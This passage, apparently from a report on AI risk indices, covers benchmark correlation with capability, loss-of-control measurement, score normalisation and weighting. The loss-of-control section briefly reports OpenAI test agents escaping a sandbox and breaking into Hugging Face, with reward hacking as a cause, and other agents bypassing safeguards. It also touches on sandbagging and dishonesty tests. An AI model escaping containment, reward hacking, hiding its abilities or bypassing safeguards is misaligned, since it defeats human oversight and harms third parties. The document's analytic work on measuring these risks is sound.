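An index that used such a test in its safety score could show risk falling even though nobody had made a model safer. Under the invented rule from the previous section, capability × (100 − safety) ÷ 100, a model with 50 on both scores has an index of 25. If its successor scores 70 on both only because it is better at tests in general, the index falls to 21.

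An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. A more capable model may repeat fewer misconceptions, which benefits its users whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues accept that some safety problems may shrink as models grow, and argue that researchers should concentrate on the ones that won't. They also caution that a low correlation doesn't make a test good, since a test that produced random scores would also have a low correlation.

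A strong link between WMDP scores and general capability is expected, because a model that knows more in general also knows more about weapons. Index builders should therefore not treat rising WMDP scores in two domains as two independent warnings. Newer results suggest that WMDP scores do not always track capability closely. In the year before Concordia's first report, the best WMDP-Cyber score rose sharply while WMDP-Chem scores rose only slightly, though scores can also level off because models are nearing a test's maximum.

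The correlations are dated. The 26 models ranged from a tiny version of Alibaba's Qwen to open-weight models that were large at the time, and none was a reasoning model of the kind that came later. Correlations are usually stronger across such a wide range than among a few leading models of similar ability, so they could well be weaker in an index limited to the frontier.

Concordia's comparison of reasoning models with other models provides an indirect check on models from 2025. If its safety scores mainly reflected general capability, reasoning models would have scored much higher on safety too. They scored roughly the same as the others, which fits the weak correlations that Ren and colleagues found for jailbreak tests. The comparison is not a proper retest, because developers may train reasoning models differently in other ways. An index builder could do better by calculating and publishing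 each safety test's correlation with general capability in every edition, as Ren and colleagues recommend for new benchmarks.

### Why loss of control is the hardest domain

The harm from loss of control is less clear than in the other three domains, where someone uses a model to attack a computer network or make a weapon, and a test can cover part of that work. Loss of control could happen in many ways, and the model would be acting against the wishes of the people running it. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists assessing this risk as a separate research priority.

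Concordia's first report cites only one loss-of-control test, MASK. Treating a low MASK score as a sign of danger means assuming that a model that lies in a short test would also lie about its own actions during real work, and that these lies would make it harder for people to stop it. MASK doesn't test either assumption, though both are plausible.

Honesty may also be easy to change. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that models became dishonest across different domains when 1–5% of the training data was contaminated. An open-weight model's MASK score therefore might not hold for a copy that someone has trained further.

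A model could also cause this kind of harm without lying. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that OpenAI identified reward hacking as a primary cause. A reward-hacking test like Gray Swan's is closer to that behaviour than an honesty test is. Index builders can only see this in hindsight, and the next serious incident may have a different cause.

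Index builders would ideally check their indicators against the base rate of harm, which is the number of harmful events divided by the number of occasions when one could have happened. For loss of control, that might be serious incidents per million agent runs. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, refers to agents that have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards, but nobody outside the companies can count such incidents reliably. According to Colville, no comprehensive US federal rule guarantees public disclosure, and Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

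The number of agent runs would be just as hard to obtain. Even with both figures, the rate would mostly describe incidents that people managed to contain. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe from these incidents also requires assuming how often a small failure turns into a large one, and there are no past catastrophes of this kind to base that assumption on.

### Proxies as early warnings

Index builders can reply that a proxy is useful if it rises before the harm occurs, even if it doesn't measure the harm itself. By the time there is a reliable base rate for AI-assisted pandemics, it will be too late for that rate to be useful. AI developers use proxies in a similar way. The Future of Life Institute found that they use WMDP and LAB-Bench in their own testing and set alert thresholds to catch early signs of danger.

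This argument is strongest when scores are low. A model that cannot answer questions about a pathogen is unlikely to guide anyone through making one. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* for developers whose models lag well behind the leaders. The framework treats a model as safe from catastrophic risk if the model's general capability is below a set threshold and it scores substantially lower on cheap benchmarks than both human experts and the frontier models of early 2024. The Frontier Model Forum describes a related method, in which a developer checks whether a new model scores consistently below an older one that it has already judged safe enough to release.

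Neither method works if the model hides its ability or refuses to answer. Both are also of little use at the frontier, because once a model beats the experts, the test can no longer rule out danger, and a few more points add little evidence of it.

Companies have acted on such warnings. According to the official announcement of the International AI Safety Report (2026), several released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The trial by Hong and colleagues doesn't show that the safeguards were a mistake, since it could not rule out a substantial effect either. A precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be small, but taking one doesn't show that the tests behind it predicted anything.

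Some evidence suggests that researchers can identify dangers in advance. In a Transformer interview (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026), the chair of the International AI Safety Report said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and pointed to early empirical evidence of them. Transformer lists deception, cheating and situational awareness among the warning signs. An index, however, would need evidence that higher scores on a particular test came before an increase in the behaviour outside the test.

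The best evidence in biology would come from repeating the laboratory trial with several generations of models. The benchmarks would deserve much more trust if novices' success rose along with scores, and less if it stayed flat while scores climbed. By a standard calculation, each trial would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from a base success rate of 6.6%. That is roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Trials of individual tasks with higher success rates, such as growing cells, would need fewer people but would represent less of the work.

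For loss of control, companies would have to disclose incidents, the number of agent runs and the test results they had before each incident. Index builders could then set an alert threshold in advance and count its timely warnings, false alarms and missed incidents. The Commons committee lists mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in current regulation.

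## Putting different tests on one scale

Attackers seeking help with chemical weapons have a 5.7% chance of getting past the safeguards of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in one attempt, and the model cheats in 8.0% of runs on a test of reward hacking. Gray Swan, which published both figures in November 2026, doesn't convert them to a common scale. The higher percentage doesn't mean that cheating is the bigger danger. Anyone combining the two scores has to decide how many points of cheating equal one point of broken safeguards. Every normalisation formula implies an answer, and so does leaving the scores unchanged.

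### Six conversion formulas

| Method | Formula | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw percentage | points scored ÷ points available × 100 | The share of the test that the model got right | Differences in difficulty between tests, and the score expected from guessing |
| Min-max | (score − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest) | The order of the models and the relative size of the gaps between them | The level: the best model gets 1 even if it did badly |
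| Z-score | (score − mean) ÷ standard deviation | The same order and relative gaps | The level: an average model gets 0, however capable the average is |
| Rank | 1 for the highest score, 2 for the next, and so on | The order | The size of every gap |
| Distance from an expert baseline | score ÷ expert score, or score − expert score | The model's position relative to people | How much the experts differed among themselves |
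| Log-odds | ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the share correct | The order, and differences between models near the maximum | The equal spacing of percentage points |

The standard deviation in the z-score is roughly the typical distance between a score and the mean. Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, so a model that gets 80% right has odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of ln 4, or about 1.39.

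The European Commission's *Step 4. Normalisation* (2023), a set of training slides for index builders, describes min-max scaling, z-scores and distance from a reference as linear. Linear methods keep the shape of the distribution, so a model far ahead of a tight group on the original test is still far ahead after the conversion. Ranking loses the size of these gaps, since scores of 90, 52 and 51 become 1, 2 and 3.

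Converting scores to log-odds stretches both ends of the scale. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while a rise from 89% to 99% adds 2.50, about six times as much. One argument for this is that the second rise cuts mistakes from eleven in a hundred to one. But if the answer key contains a few errors, log-odds will magnify their effect near the top of the scale, where the best models score.

The Commission also warns that different methods may lead to different rankings. Even a single method can produce two rankings of the same models.

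### How a new model can reverse an old ranking

Three invented models take one cyber test and one biology test, on which a higher score means more dangerous capability.

| Model | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 60 |
| Y | 50 | 52 |
| Z | 20 | 40 |

The builder uses min-max scaling with the lowest and highest scores in the table. On cyber, the range runs from 20 to 50, so X gets 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67 and Y gets 1. On biology, the range runs from 40 to 60, so X gets 1 and Y gets 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60. Z gets 0 on both. With equal weights:

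X = (0.67 + 1.00) ÷ 2 = 0.83

Y = (1.00 + 0.60) ÷ 2 = 0.80

X looks slightly riskier. A competitor then releases model W, which scores 45 on cyber and 100 on biology. The cyber range stays the same, but the biology range now runs from 40 to 100. X's biology score drops to 20 ÷ 60 = 0.33 and Y's to 12 ÷ 60 = 0.20:

X = (0.67 + 0.33) ÷ 2 = 0.50

Y = (1.00 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.60

Y has passed X, although nobody has retested either model.

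This happens because the range determines how much a point on one test counts relative to a point on the other. Before W was added, one biology point was worth 1.5 cyber points, so X's 8-point lead in biology outweighed Y's 10-point lead in cyber. Adding W tripled the biology range, so a biology point was worth only half a cyber point and X's lead no longer outweighed Y's. The relative influence of the tests changed even though their nominal weights stayed equal.

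The other methods that compare models with each other have the same weakness.

| Method | Before W | After W |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | X leads, 0.83 to 0.80 | Y leads, 0.60 to 0.50 |
| Z-score | X leads, 0.70 to 0.62 | Y leads, 0.25 to −0.01 |
| Average rank | X and Y tie at 1.5 | Y leads, 2 to 2.5 |
| Raw percentage | Y leads, 51 to 50 | No change |
| Log-odds | Y leads, 0.04 to 0.00 | No change |

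Raw percentages and log-odds avoid this problem because they use only a model's own score. They may still be wrong about X and Y, because treating a point in cyber as equal to a point in biology is no better justified than the other exchange rates. W's perfect score also has infinite log-odds, so the builder would have to cap it at some arbitrary value.

In *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, the economist Welsch argues that methods that take their minimum, maximum, mean or standard deviation from the data are inappropriate for comparisons over time, because these values can change as new observations come in. He also shows that rankings can be inconsistent. Suppose the levels of three pollutants are 2, 6 and 3 in one year, 4, 4 and 4 in the next, and 1, 5 and 5 in the year after that. Two pollutants rise from the first year to the second, and two rise from the second to the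 third, but two are lower in the third year than in the first. An AI index that ranked each model generation only against the one before could likewise show two increases in a row even if the third generation would rank below the first.

### What a percentage rise means

Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, on which differences can be compared but the zero is a convention. This is why 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Going from 10°C to 20°C doubles the number in Celsius but raises it by only 36% in Fahrenheit, from 50° to 68°. Mass is on a ratio scale, because zero means no mass, so a bag that weighs twice as much as another in kilograms also weighs twice as much in pounds.

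Formally, one can replace a value x on an interval scale with ax + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number, and lose nothing. On a ratio scale, only ax is allowed. The percentage change from x₁ to x₂ then becomes

a(x₂ − x₁) ÷ (ax₁ + b)

If b is zero, a cancels out and the percentage is the same in every unit. Otherwise, the percentage depends on b, which the scale's designer chose.

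Some AI results do have a true zero. Gray Swan measures safeguards against chemical misuse by the chance that an attack succeeds within one attempt, and zero means that no attacks succeed. The chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and it is fair to say that Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards fail about four times as often under these attacks. But this doesn't make Neon four times as dangerous, because a model could still be dangerous even if no attack on this test succeeded.

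Knowledge tests are harder to interpret. In Concordia's first report, the best score on WMDP-Cyber rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year. Because each question has four options, the usual correction for guessing moves the zero to 25:

corrected score = (score − 25) ÷ (100 − 25) × 100

It assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks at random, which is a simplification, since a model can often rule out one or two options. The same year of progress then has at least four descriptions:

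| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 68.9 | 88.0 | Up 28% |
| Score corrected for guessing | 58.5 | 84.0 | Up 44% |
| Errors | 31.1 | 12.0 | Down 61% |
| Log-odds | 0.80 | 1.99 | Up 1.2 |

All four are correct. A writer could choose the 61% to alarm readers or the 28% to calm them. The rise of 1.2 in log-odds means the odds of a right answer multiplied by about 3.3, from 2.2:1 to 7.3:1. Calling it a 150% rise would be meaningless, because log-odds are zero at a score of 50%, which has no special significance on this test.

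The choice of measure can also change which skill seems to be growing fastest. Over the same year, the best score on CyBench, the set of hacking puzzles, rose from 25 to 40. This 60% rise was more than double the rise on WMDP-Cyber. But errors on CyBench fell by 20% and log-odds rose by 0.7, both much smaller changes than on WMDP-Cyber. A report that gave one percentage for each test could therefore support the claim that practical hacking skill was growing faster than knowledge, or the opposite claim, depending on the measure it used. Publishing the two raw scores for each test, along with the score expected from guessing, would let readers make either comparison.

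The same problem affects a finished index. Concordia AI reported a 31% rise in its highest cyber risk index over that year. Suppose the index had gone from 40 to 52.4. Adding 20 points to every model's index would have made the rise 21%, and subtracting 20 would have made it 62%, without changing the ranking of the models. Concordia AI's later headline, that risk indices had risen "severalfold", is an even stronger claim about ratios. It would be justified only if zero on the index meant no risk, or at least no risk of the kind the tests cover.

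### Which rankings survive a change of units

Rankings require less of an index than percentages do, because a higher index only has to mean more risk. But rankings can still depend on the units. Welsch gives an example from the Netherlands, where sulphur dioxide pollution fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare between 1980 and 1985, while phosphorus pollution rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The plain average fell from 258 to 255, suggesting less pollution. But phosphorus over-fertilises water and soil about ten times as much as nitrogen does, so a statistician could equally well express the phosphorus as the equivalent 3,060 and 3,100 kilotons of nitrogen. The average then rises from 1,635 to 1,650.

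The geometric mean falls by about 1.8% in both units, from 253.5 to 249.0 with phosphorus and from 801.6 to 787.4 with nitrogen. Multiplying one indicator by ten multiplies the geometric mean for every year by the same amount, so the order of the years cannot change.

Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which indices have this property in general. They call an index meaningful if no permitted change of scale can alter its rankings. Their answer depends on which changes are permitted:

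| Permitted changes of scale | Index whose rankings survive |
|---|---|
| A separate zero and a separate unit for each indicator, as with temperatures | Only an index that ranks by one indicator and ignores the rest |
| A separate zero for each indicator, but one change of unit for all | Weighted arithmetic mean |
| A separate unit for each indicator, but no change of zero, as with masses | Weighted geometric mean |
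| A mixture of temperature-like and mass-like indicators | Only an index that ranks by one indicator |

These results hold only if the index is continuous, so that a tiny change in an indicator never makes it jump. For the two means, the index must also rise whenever one indicator rises and the others stay the same, and for the geometric mean all values must be positive. An index that ranks by a single indicator doesn't always rise in this way, because it ignores the other indicators. If the builder requires that it does, and each indicator has its own arbitrary zero and unit, no index is meaningful. The weights are taken as given, and "meaningful" is a technical term here, so even a geometric mean of irrelevant tests could qualify.

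Published indices often ignore such conditions. Böhringer and Jochem (2007), in *Measuring the Immeasurable*, reviewed the sustainability indices that policymakers use and found that these indices fail fundamental scientific requirements.

AI benchmarks don't fit neatly into the table. Switching to a geometric mean works only if everyone agrees where zero is. Using raw percentages, the geometric mean of X's two scores is 49.0 and Y's is 51.0, so Y leads. If the biology test has four options and the builder corrects it for guessing, X's biology score becomes 46.7 and Y's becomes 36. The geometric means are then 43.2 for X and 42.4 for Y, so moving the zero on one test puts X ahead. Switching to log-odds is a bigger change than any in the table, because it alters the spacing of the scores as well as the zero and the unit.

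Min-max scaling produces the same ranking whether the builder records task lengths in minutes or hours, because it takes the zero and the unit from the models in the table. This is consistent with Ebert and Welsch's result, which is about indices that compare two cases using only their own values. With min-max scaling, the comparison can also depend on other models, which is why W could reverse the order of X and Y. A builder who wants rankings that depend on neither units nor other models has to fix the zero and the unit some other way.

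### Fixed reference points

The Celsius scale gets its zero from the freezing point of water and its unit from the distance to the boiling point. A benchmark could have two fixed points as well, such as the score of an untrained person and the score of an expert:

normalised score = (score − novice score) ÷ (expert score − novice score)

A model that scores 0.5 would be halfway from novice to expert on that test, and the release of a new model would not change its score. Adding scores from different tests still assumes that the distance from novice to expert is equally important in each, but at least the assumption is visible, so people can argue about it.

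The simplest version divides each model's score by the expert score alone. If experts score 80 on the cyber test and 50 on the biology test, X averages 0.85 and Y averages 0.83, both before and after W is added. But if the builder recruited weaker hackers, who score 50, and better biologists, who score 80, Y would lead by 0.825 to 0.775. The choice of experts can therefore reverse a ranking, as a new model can, but only once if the builder keeps the same baseline.

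A small error in the human baseline also affects every model's score. On the DNA and protein sequence test in Concordia's first report, GPT-5 scored 71.5 and humans scored 79, which put GPT-5 9% below the baseline. If a different group of people had scored 70, GPT-5 would have been 2% above it.

The UK AI Security Institute describes models' cyber skills by how much experience a person would need to do the same tasks. In 2023, models could complete apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year of experience. By 2025, they had started to complete expert-level tasks, which typically need more than ten years. This scale is easier to understand than a rise in a test score, and it doesn't depend on which other models the Institute tested. However, moving from one year to ten doesn't mean that models became ten times as skilled, because people don't learn the same amount every year.

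The score at which a model matches an expert can also differ from the score at which it becomes dangerous, because some harmful tasks may need less than an expert and others may need several experts and a laboratory. A builder could instead set the upper point at the score where a model becomes dangerous, so that 1 would mean the same thing in every domain. Pollution indices can do something similar because limits on pollution already exist. One index that Welsch describes runs its scales from 50% to 500% of US air quality standards. He adds that even fixed points like these are always somewhat arbitrary.

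AI has few limits of this kind for an index to use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes that a threshold stated as a quantity of risk would measure risk directly, but that companies couldn't apply one reliably because estimating future risks is too complex and uncertain. Instead, companies have largely converged on "non-expert uplift", which asks whether a model gives enough help to people without specialist training. That is a sensible question, but someone would have to work out which benchmark score corresponds to it. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks to assess their models, unlike most other developers. An index builder could therefore take numbers from a few companies' policies, but would have to invent them for the rest.

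Companies also disagree about whether to compare a model with a fixed standard or with the risk that other available models already create. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, but that a standard that moves with other models could allow "risk creep". If each model generation scores 5 points worse than the last, comparing it only with its predecessor shows a 5-point rise every time, which may look tolerable, even though the total rise from the original standard reaches 15 points by the third generation. The fixed standard is clearly better for an index meant to show a trend, even if a company has reasons to use the moving one for its own decisions.

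Developers have an interest in where the threshold for danger is set, so it would be better if someone else set it. The European Commission's AI Office is one candidate. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office still enforces rules whose key terms, including "frontier", depend partly on the providers' own criteria. She proposes a public taxonomy that would reveal, but not dictate, choices such as what a company counts as safe and when it stops testing. That would help index builders understand why two companies' thresholds differ, but it would not give them a common threshold.

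A US proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), goes further. It says AI has "no common measuring stick" and calls for hazard levels set jointly by the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months, along with the safeguards each level requires. The levels are modelled on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories.

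A developer could tell from such levels which safeguards it needs, but the levels would only be ranks. A model at level 4 would not be twice as dangerous as one at level 2, and averaging a 4 for cyber with a 2 for biology would treat the steps between levels as equal. Index builders would also need the agencies to publish the test scores at which each level begins.

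## How much each domain counts

Even if every risk domain had an agreed scale, combining the domains into one figure for overall risk would require deciding how much a point of cyber risk counts relative to a point of biological risk. Concordia AI avoids this decision by publishing a separate index for each domain. A reader who averages the four indices makes the decision by giving each domain a weight of 25%.

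For an index of two domains that the builder adds together,

overall risk = w₁ × cyber risk + w₂ × biological risk

If biological risk rises by one point, cyber risk has to fall by w₂ ÷ w₁ points to keep the total the same. The ratio of the weights is therefore an exchange rate. Decancq and Lugo (2008), in *Setting Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-being and Deprivation*, argue that a set of weights is reasonable only if the exchange rates it implies are acceptable. (The rate is constant only under addition. With a geometric mean it changes with the scores.)

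### Where the weights come from

Using equal weights assumes that a point is worth the same in every domain. Equal weights are the norm in indices of progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, according to *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe's Sustainable Development Goal performance*, which weights its own 166 indicators equally. Because 57 of them concern the environment, that domain makes up 34% of the index, although nobody chose that figure. *Developing the multi-dimensional mobility divide index (MDI)*, which presents a public transport index, rejects equal weights for this reason.

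Under expert judgement, a panel might divide 100 tokens among the domains. This assumes that the experts can compare the dangers and know how the formula will use their tokens. An expert may be thinking of importance in general, while the formula uses the tokens as exchange rates between domains. *Step 5*, Kovacic's European Commission training slides, lists importance and exchange rates as two separate meanings of a weight.

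Judgements about weights can affect where a lot of money goes. The World Bank scores countries' policies in four clusters and uses the result to allocate its cheapest loans. Governance has a weight of 0.68, and the other three clusters have 0.08 each.

Statistical methods derive the weights from the scores themselves. Principal component analysis, which *Safetywashing* uses for its general capability score, assumes that the index should measure the largest differences between models. *The Use of Information Entropy and Expert Opinion* combines this approach with expert judgment. Experts set a minimum and maximum weight for each indicator, and the method chooses the weights within those limits that best separate the cases.

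Finally, a builder can weight domains by severity of harm. Suppose that moving from 0 to 100 on the biological scale adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, and the same move on the cyber scale adds 50. Biology then gets 20 times the weight of cyber. This method comes closest to the definition of risk, but someone has to estimate the harm, and the weights are right only if every point on a scale adds the same amount of harm.

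The choice matters a great deal. For example, a hypothetical group of models might have cyber scores with a standard deviation of 15 and uncorrelated biology scores with a standard deviation of 3.

| Source of weights | What it assumes | Cyber points equal to one biology point |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | A point is worth the same in both domains | 1 |
| Experts, who give biology 60 tokens and cyber 40 | The experts can compare the dangers | 1.5 |
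| Principal components of the scores as they stand | The index should capture the largest differences between models | 0 |
| Weights that equalise the two domains' influence | Both domains should do as much to separate the models | 5 |
| Severity, at 1,000 deaths to 50 | The estimates are right, and harm rises in step with the score | 20 |

Principal component analysis gives biology no weight, because the models' scores differ most in cyber and their biology scores are uncorrelated with their cyber scores. Another statistical method, which equalises the domains' influence, makes one biology point count as much as five cyber points.

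### Nominal and effective weight

A nominal weight is the multiplier in the formula. An effective weight is the share of the variation in the finished index that a domain accounts for, and the two can be far apart. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure the effective weight by asking how much less the index would vary, on average, if one domain's score were fixed:

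Sᵢ = variance of E(y | xᵢ) ÷ variance of y

Here y is the index, xᵢ is the score in domain i, and E(y | xᵢ) is the average index of all models with that score. S for biology is 0 if the average index is the same at every biology score, and 1 if the biology score completely determines the index. If the relationship is a straight line, S is the squared correlation between the domain score and the index.

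When the domains are uncorrelated, the formula becomes

Sᵢ = wᵢ²σᵢ² ÷ (w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + …)

where σ is the standard deviation. In the invented group, with equal weights, cyber contributes (0.5 × 15)² = 56.25 to the variance and biology contributes (0.5 × 3)² = 2.25. Cyber therefore accounts for 96% of the index's variance and biology for 4%. The builder could truthfully announce that biology has half the weight, and the ranking would still be almost entirely a ranking by cyber.

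Unequal weights cause a similar problem, because the formula squares them. If two uncorrelated domains vary equally, a domain with twice the weight of the other has four times the influence.

The builder can give the two domains equal influence by setting the weights at 1/6 for cyber and 5/6 for biology. But one biology point then counts as much as five cyber points, instead of one. If the builder had set both scales so that a point meant the same amount of danger in each domain, the new weights would undo that.

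A low effective weight is not always a fault. If every model scored exactly 90 on biological risk, biology would have an effective weight of zero, even though all the models might be dangerous. Effective weight measures how much a domain separates the models in a particular group, so it can change when the builder adds a model. It is a good check on a ranking but little help in judging how high the risk is.

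Correlation between indicators can also make the nominal weights almost irrelevant. In the 2009 edition of the UN's Human Development Index, the weights ranged from 11% for school enrolment to 33% each for life expectancy and income. Paruolo and colleagues found that fixing any one of the four indicators would have cut the index's variance by 77% to 84%. The indicators ranked countries so similarly that the weights were "little more than cosmetic".

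### Counting biology and chemistry as two domains

Suppose an index has three domains with equal weights and equal standard deviations. Biology and chemistry scores have a correlation of 0.7, and cyber scores are uncorrelated with both. Paruolo and colleagues' measure gives cyber 23%, and biology and chemistry 66% each. The figures add up to more than 100% because fixing a model's biology score also removes much of the variation in its chemistry score.

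Splitting each score into a shared part and a part of its own shows where the extra influence comes from:

biology = shared + biology only

chemistry = shared + chemistry only

index = (cyber + 2 × shared + biology only + chemistry only) ÷ 3

If biology and chemistry are separate domains, the part they share enters the index twice. To count it once, the builder can average the two into a single domain with the same weight as cyber.

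| Share of the index's variance | Two domains | One merged domain |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 23% | 54% |
| Shared by biology and chemistry | 64% | 38% |
| Specific to biology or to chemistry | 14% | 8% |

(The middle column adds up to 101% because of rounding.) Cyber's share more than doubles, though no model's score has changed.

Whether the double counting is a mistake depends on why the two scores move together. If the same laboratory knowledge would help someone make both a pathogen and a nerve agent, it adds to two separate terms of the risk sum and should count twice. But if both tests mostly reward general ability, the builder has mistakenly counted that ability twice. *Safetywashing* reports strong correlations between WMDP scores and general capability, which suggests that at least some of the double counting is of this second kind.

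Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, offer a way to measure the problem. They predict each indicator from all the others, then calculate how much of the index's variance is explained by the part the others don't predict. In the example, only 12 of biology's 66 percentage points come from its own variation, and the other 54 come from its correlation with chemistry.

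When correlation accounts for most of a domain's influence, changing its weight may do little. The Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly countries run their oil, gas and mining sectors, gives reporting practices a weight of 0.4 and three other components 0.2 each. Becker and colleagues found that, with influences rescaled to add up to 1, reporting had an influence of 0.30 and the others had between 0.21 and 0.28. Giving reporting exactly twice the influence of each of the others would have required a weight of −0.46 on safeguards and quality controls, so better controls would have lowered a country's score. Paruolo and colleagues tried the same exercise on five indices, and in four of them no set of positive weights could produce the importance the builders had stated.

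Weighting by principal components makes the imbalance worse. In the three-domain example, it gives biology and chemistry 50% each and cyber nothing. If cyber had a correlation of 0.1 with both, it would get 12%. The calculation doesn't include how many people a cyberattack or a pathogen could kill, so even a harmless domain gains weight if it correlates with the others.

Weighting by principal components makes sense when every test is an imperfect measure of the same thing, as with the general capability score in *Safetywashing*. It makes much less sense for risk, because a model that is exceptional only at hacking could still do great damage. Paruolo and colleagues object that such weights leave out any judgement about what matters and are hard to explain. They mention an index of market regulation whose builders replaced principal components with a simpler method.

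A domain can also lose influence on an index if it correlates negatively with the others. The Good Country Index, which rates countries on what they contribute to the world, has seven components with equal weights. Peace and security correlates negatively with the other six, and its share of the total influence is 1.7% instead of the intended 14.3%. The same could happen in an AI index if the developers whose models were best at hacking also had the strongest safeguards on biology. High cyber risk and low biological risk would then partly cancel out, and the models would look more alike than they are. Becker and colleagues generally advise against combining negatively correlated indicators, and cite a sustainability index for which reviewers recommended showing the components separately.

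### Exchange rates that nobody has defended

Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, makes a more basic objection to what he calls "mashup indices", whose builders freely choose both the indicators and the weights. He contrasts them with gross domestic product, which also adds up very different things but uses prices as weights. In a competitive market, a price reflects what people will give up for a good, and economists have theories about when prices are misleading and how to correct them. The builder of a mashup index has no such guidance, so nobody has had to justify the index's trade-offs between indicators, which are rarely explicit.

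The Human Development Index has some odd hidden rates. Decancq and Lugo calculated that an extra year of life expectancy counted as much in the index as nearly $7,000 of income per person in Belgium, but only about $300 in Côte d'Ivoire. This is because the index uses the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar counts for more in a poor country. There are good reasons to use the logarithm, but a reader is unlikely to guess that it makes a year of life worth more than 20 times as much in Belgium. The index's builders cite the economist Amartya Sen's work on human capabilities, but Ravallion questions whether Sen's writings give any guidance on how to value life against income.

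An AI risk index also has to set how many points of cyber risk equal one point of biological risk. Market prices could not settle this, because the price of a hacking tool reflects its value to the buyer and leaves out most of the harm to the victims. There is also no fixed answer while the scales are arbitrary. Experts could more easily compare two described situations, such as a model that can run a ransomware attack on a hospital network and a model that can guide a trained biologist through making a known virus. Other experts could then at least point out errors in their answers.

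Builders can reasonably defend equal weights as a convention that anyone can understand and reproduce, without claiming to have measured how dangerous each domain is. A builder who has committed to equal weights also cannot adjust them afterwards to move a favoured developer up the table. *Nation-based peer assessment* defends equal weights as a way to avoid subjective bias, and publishes the results for each indicator so that readers can see poor scores that the average would hide.

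Equal weighting prevents a builder from adjusting the weights, but the builder can still change how much a domain counts by splitting or merging domains. In an equally weighted index of cyber, biology, chemistry and loss of control, biology and chemistry together make up half the total. Merging them into one domain cuts their share to a third. Equal weighting therefore works best if the builder fixes the list of domains in advance and publishes the domain scores next to the average. It doesn't support a claim such as "overall risk has doubled", which requires the weights to reflect correctly how much a point in one domain matters compared with a point in another.

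Becker and colleagues describe a compromise used in the Global Innovation Index, which gives each indicator a weight of either 0.5 or 1. This scheme is easy to explain, and the lower weight can reduce the influence of an indicator that would otherwise dominate.

Experts who cannot agree on a weight may still agree on a range. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, start from an agreed minimum and maximum for each weight and check whether a comparison comes out the same way throughout. Suppose Model M scores 60 on cyber and 40 on biology, and Model N scores 50 and 55. If w is the weight on biology and the rest goes to cyber, then

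M − N = 10 × (1 − w) − 15 × w = 10 − 25w

Model M has the higher index if biology's weight, w, is below 0.4, and model N does if w is above 0.4. If the experts agree that w should be between 0.5 and 0.8, N ranks as riskier at every weight in that range. If their range is 0.3 to 0.6, the ranking depends on the weight chosen, and the builder should say that the index cannot rank the two models. Testing a range of weights answers part of Ravallion's objection, since it shows which rankings depend on weights chosen without justification. The method still requires experts to agree on the range.

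### Two ratings of companies

SaferAI states the weights behind its ratings of companies' safety policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) score each policy from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, and weight each criterion by their own view of its importance for managing risk. The criteria fall under four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

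Stelling and colleagues calculate a ceiling by taking the best score any developer achieved on each criterion and combining these scores with the usual weights. In the March 2026 version, the ceiling is 51%, almost three times the median of 18%.

| Developer | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
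| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Ceiling | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

In the published scores, Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because it does much better on governance. If identification and analysis together counted for 60% of the total instead of 50%, OpenAI would lead by half a point. The order of the top two therefore depends on the choice of weights, about which reasonable people could disagree, but no plausible weights would bring Cohere, at 8%, close to them.

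The equal weights on the four dimensions work roughly as intended. Each dimension's squared correlation with the overall score is 60% for analysis, 67% for identification, 70% for governance and 79% for treatment. These figures are approximate because they cover only 12 developers, but no dimension dominates as cyber did in the invented example.

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Reviewers read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in each domain within their expertise, deciding for themselves how much each indicator in that domain matters.

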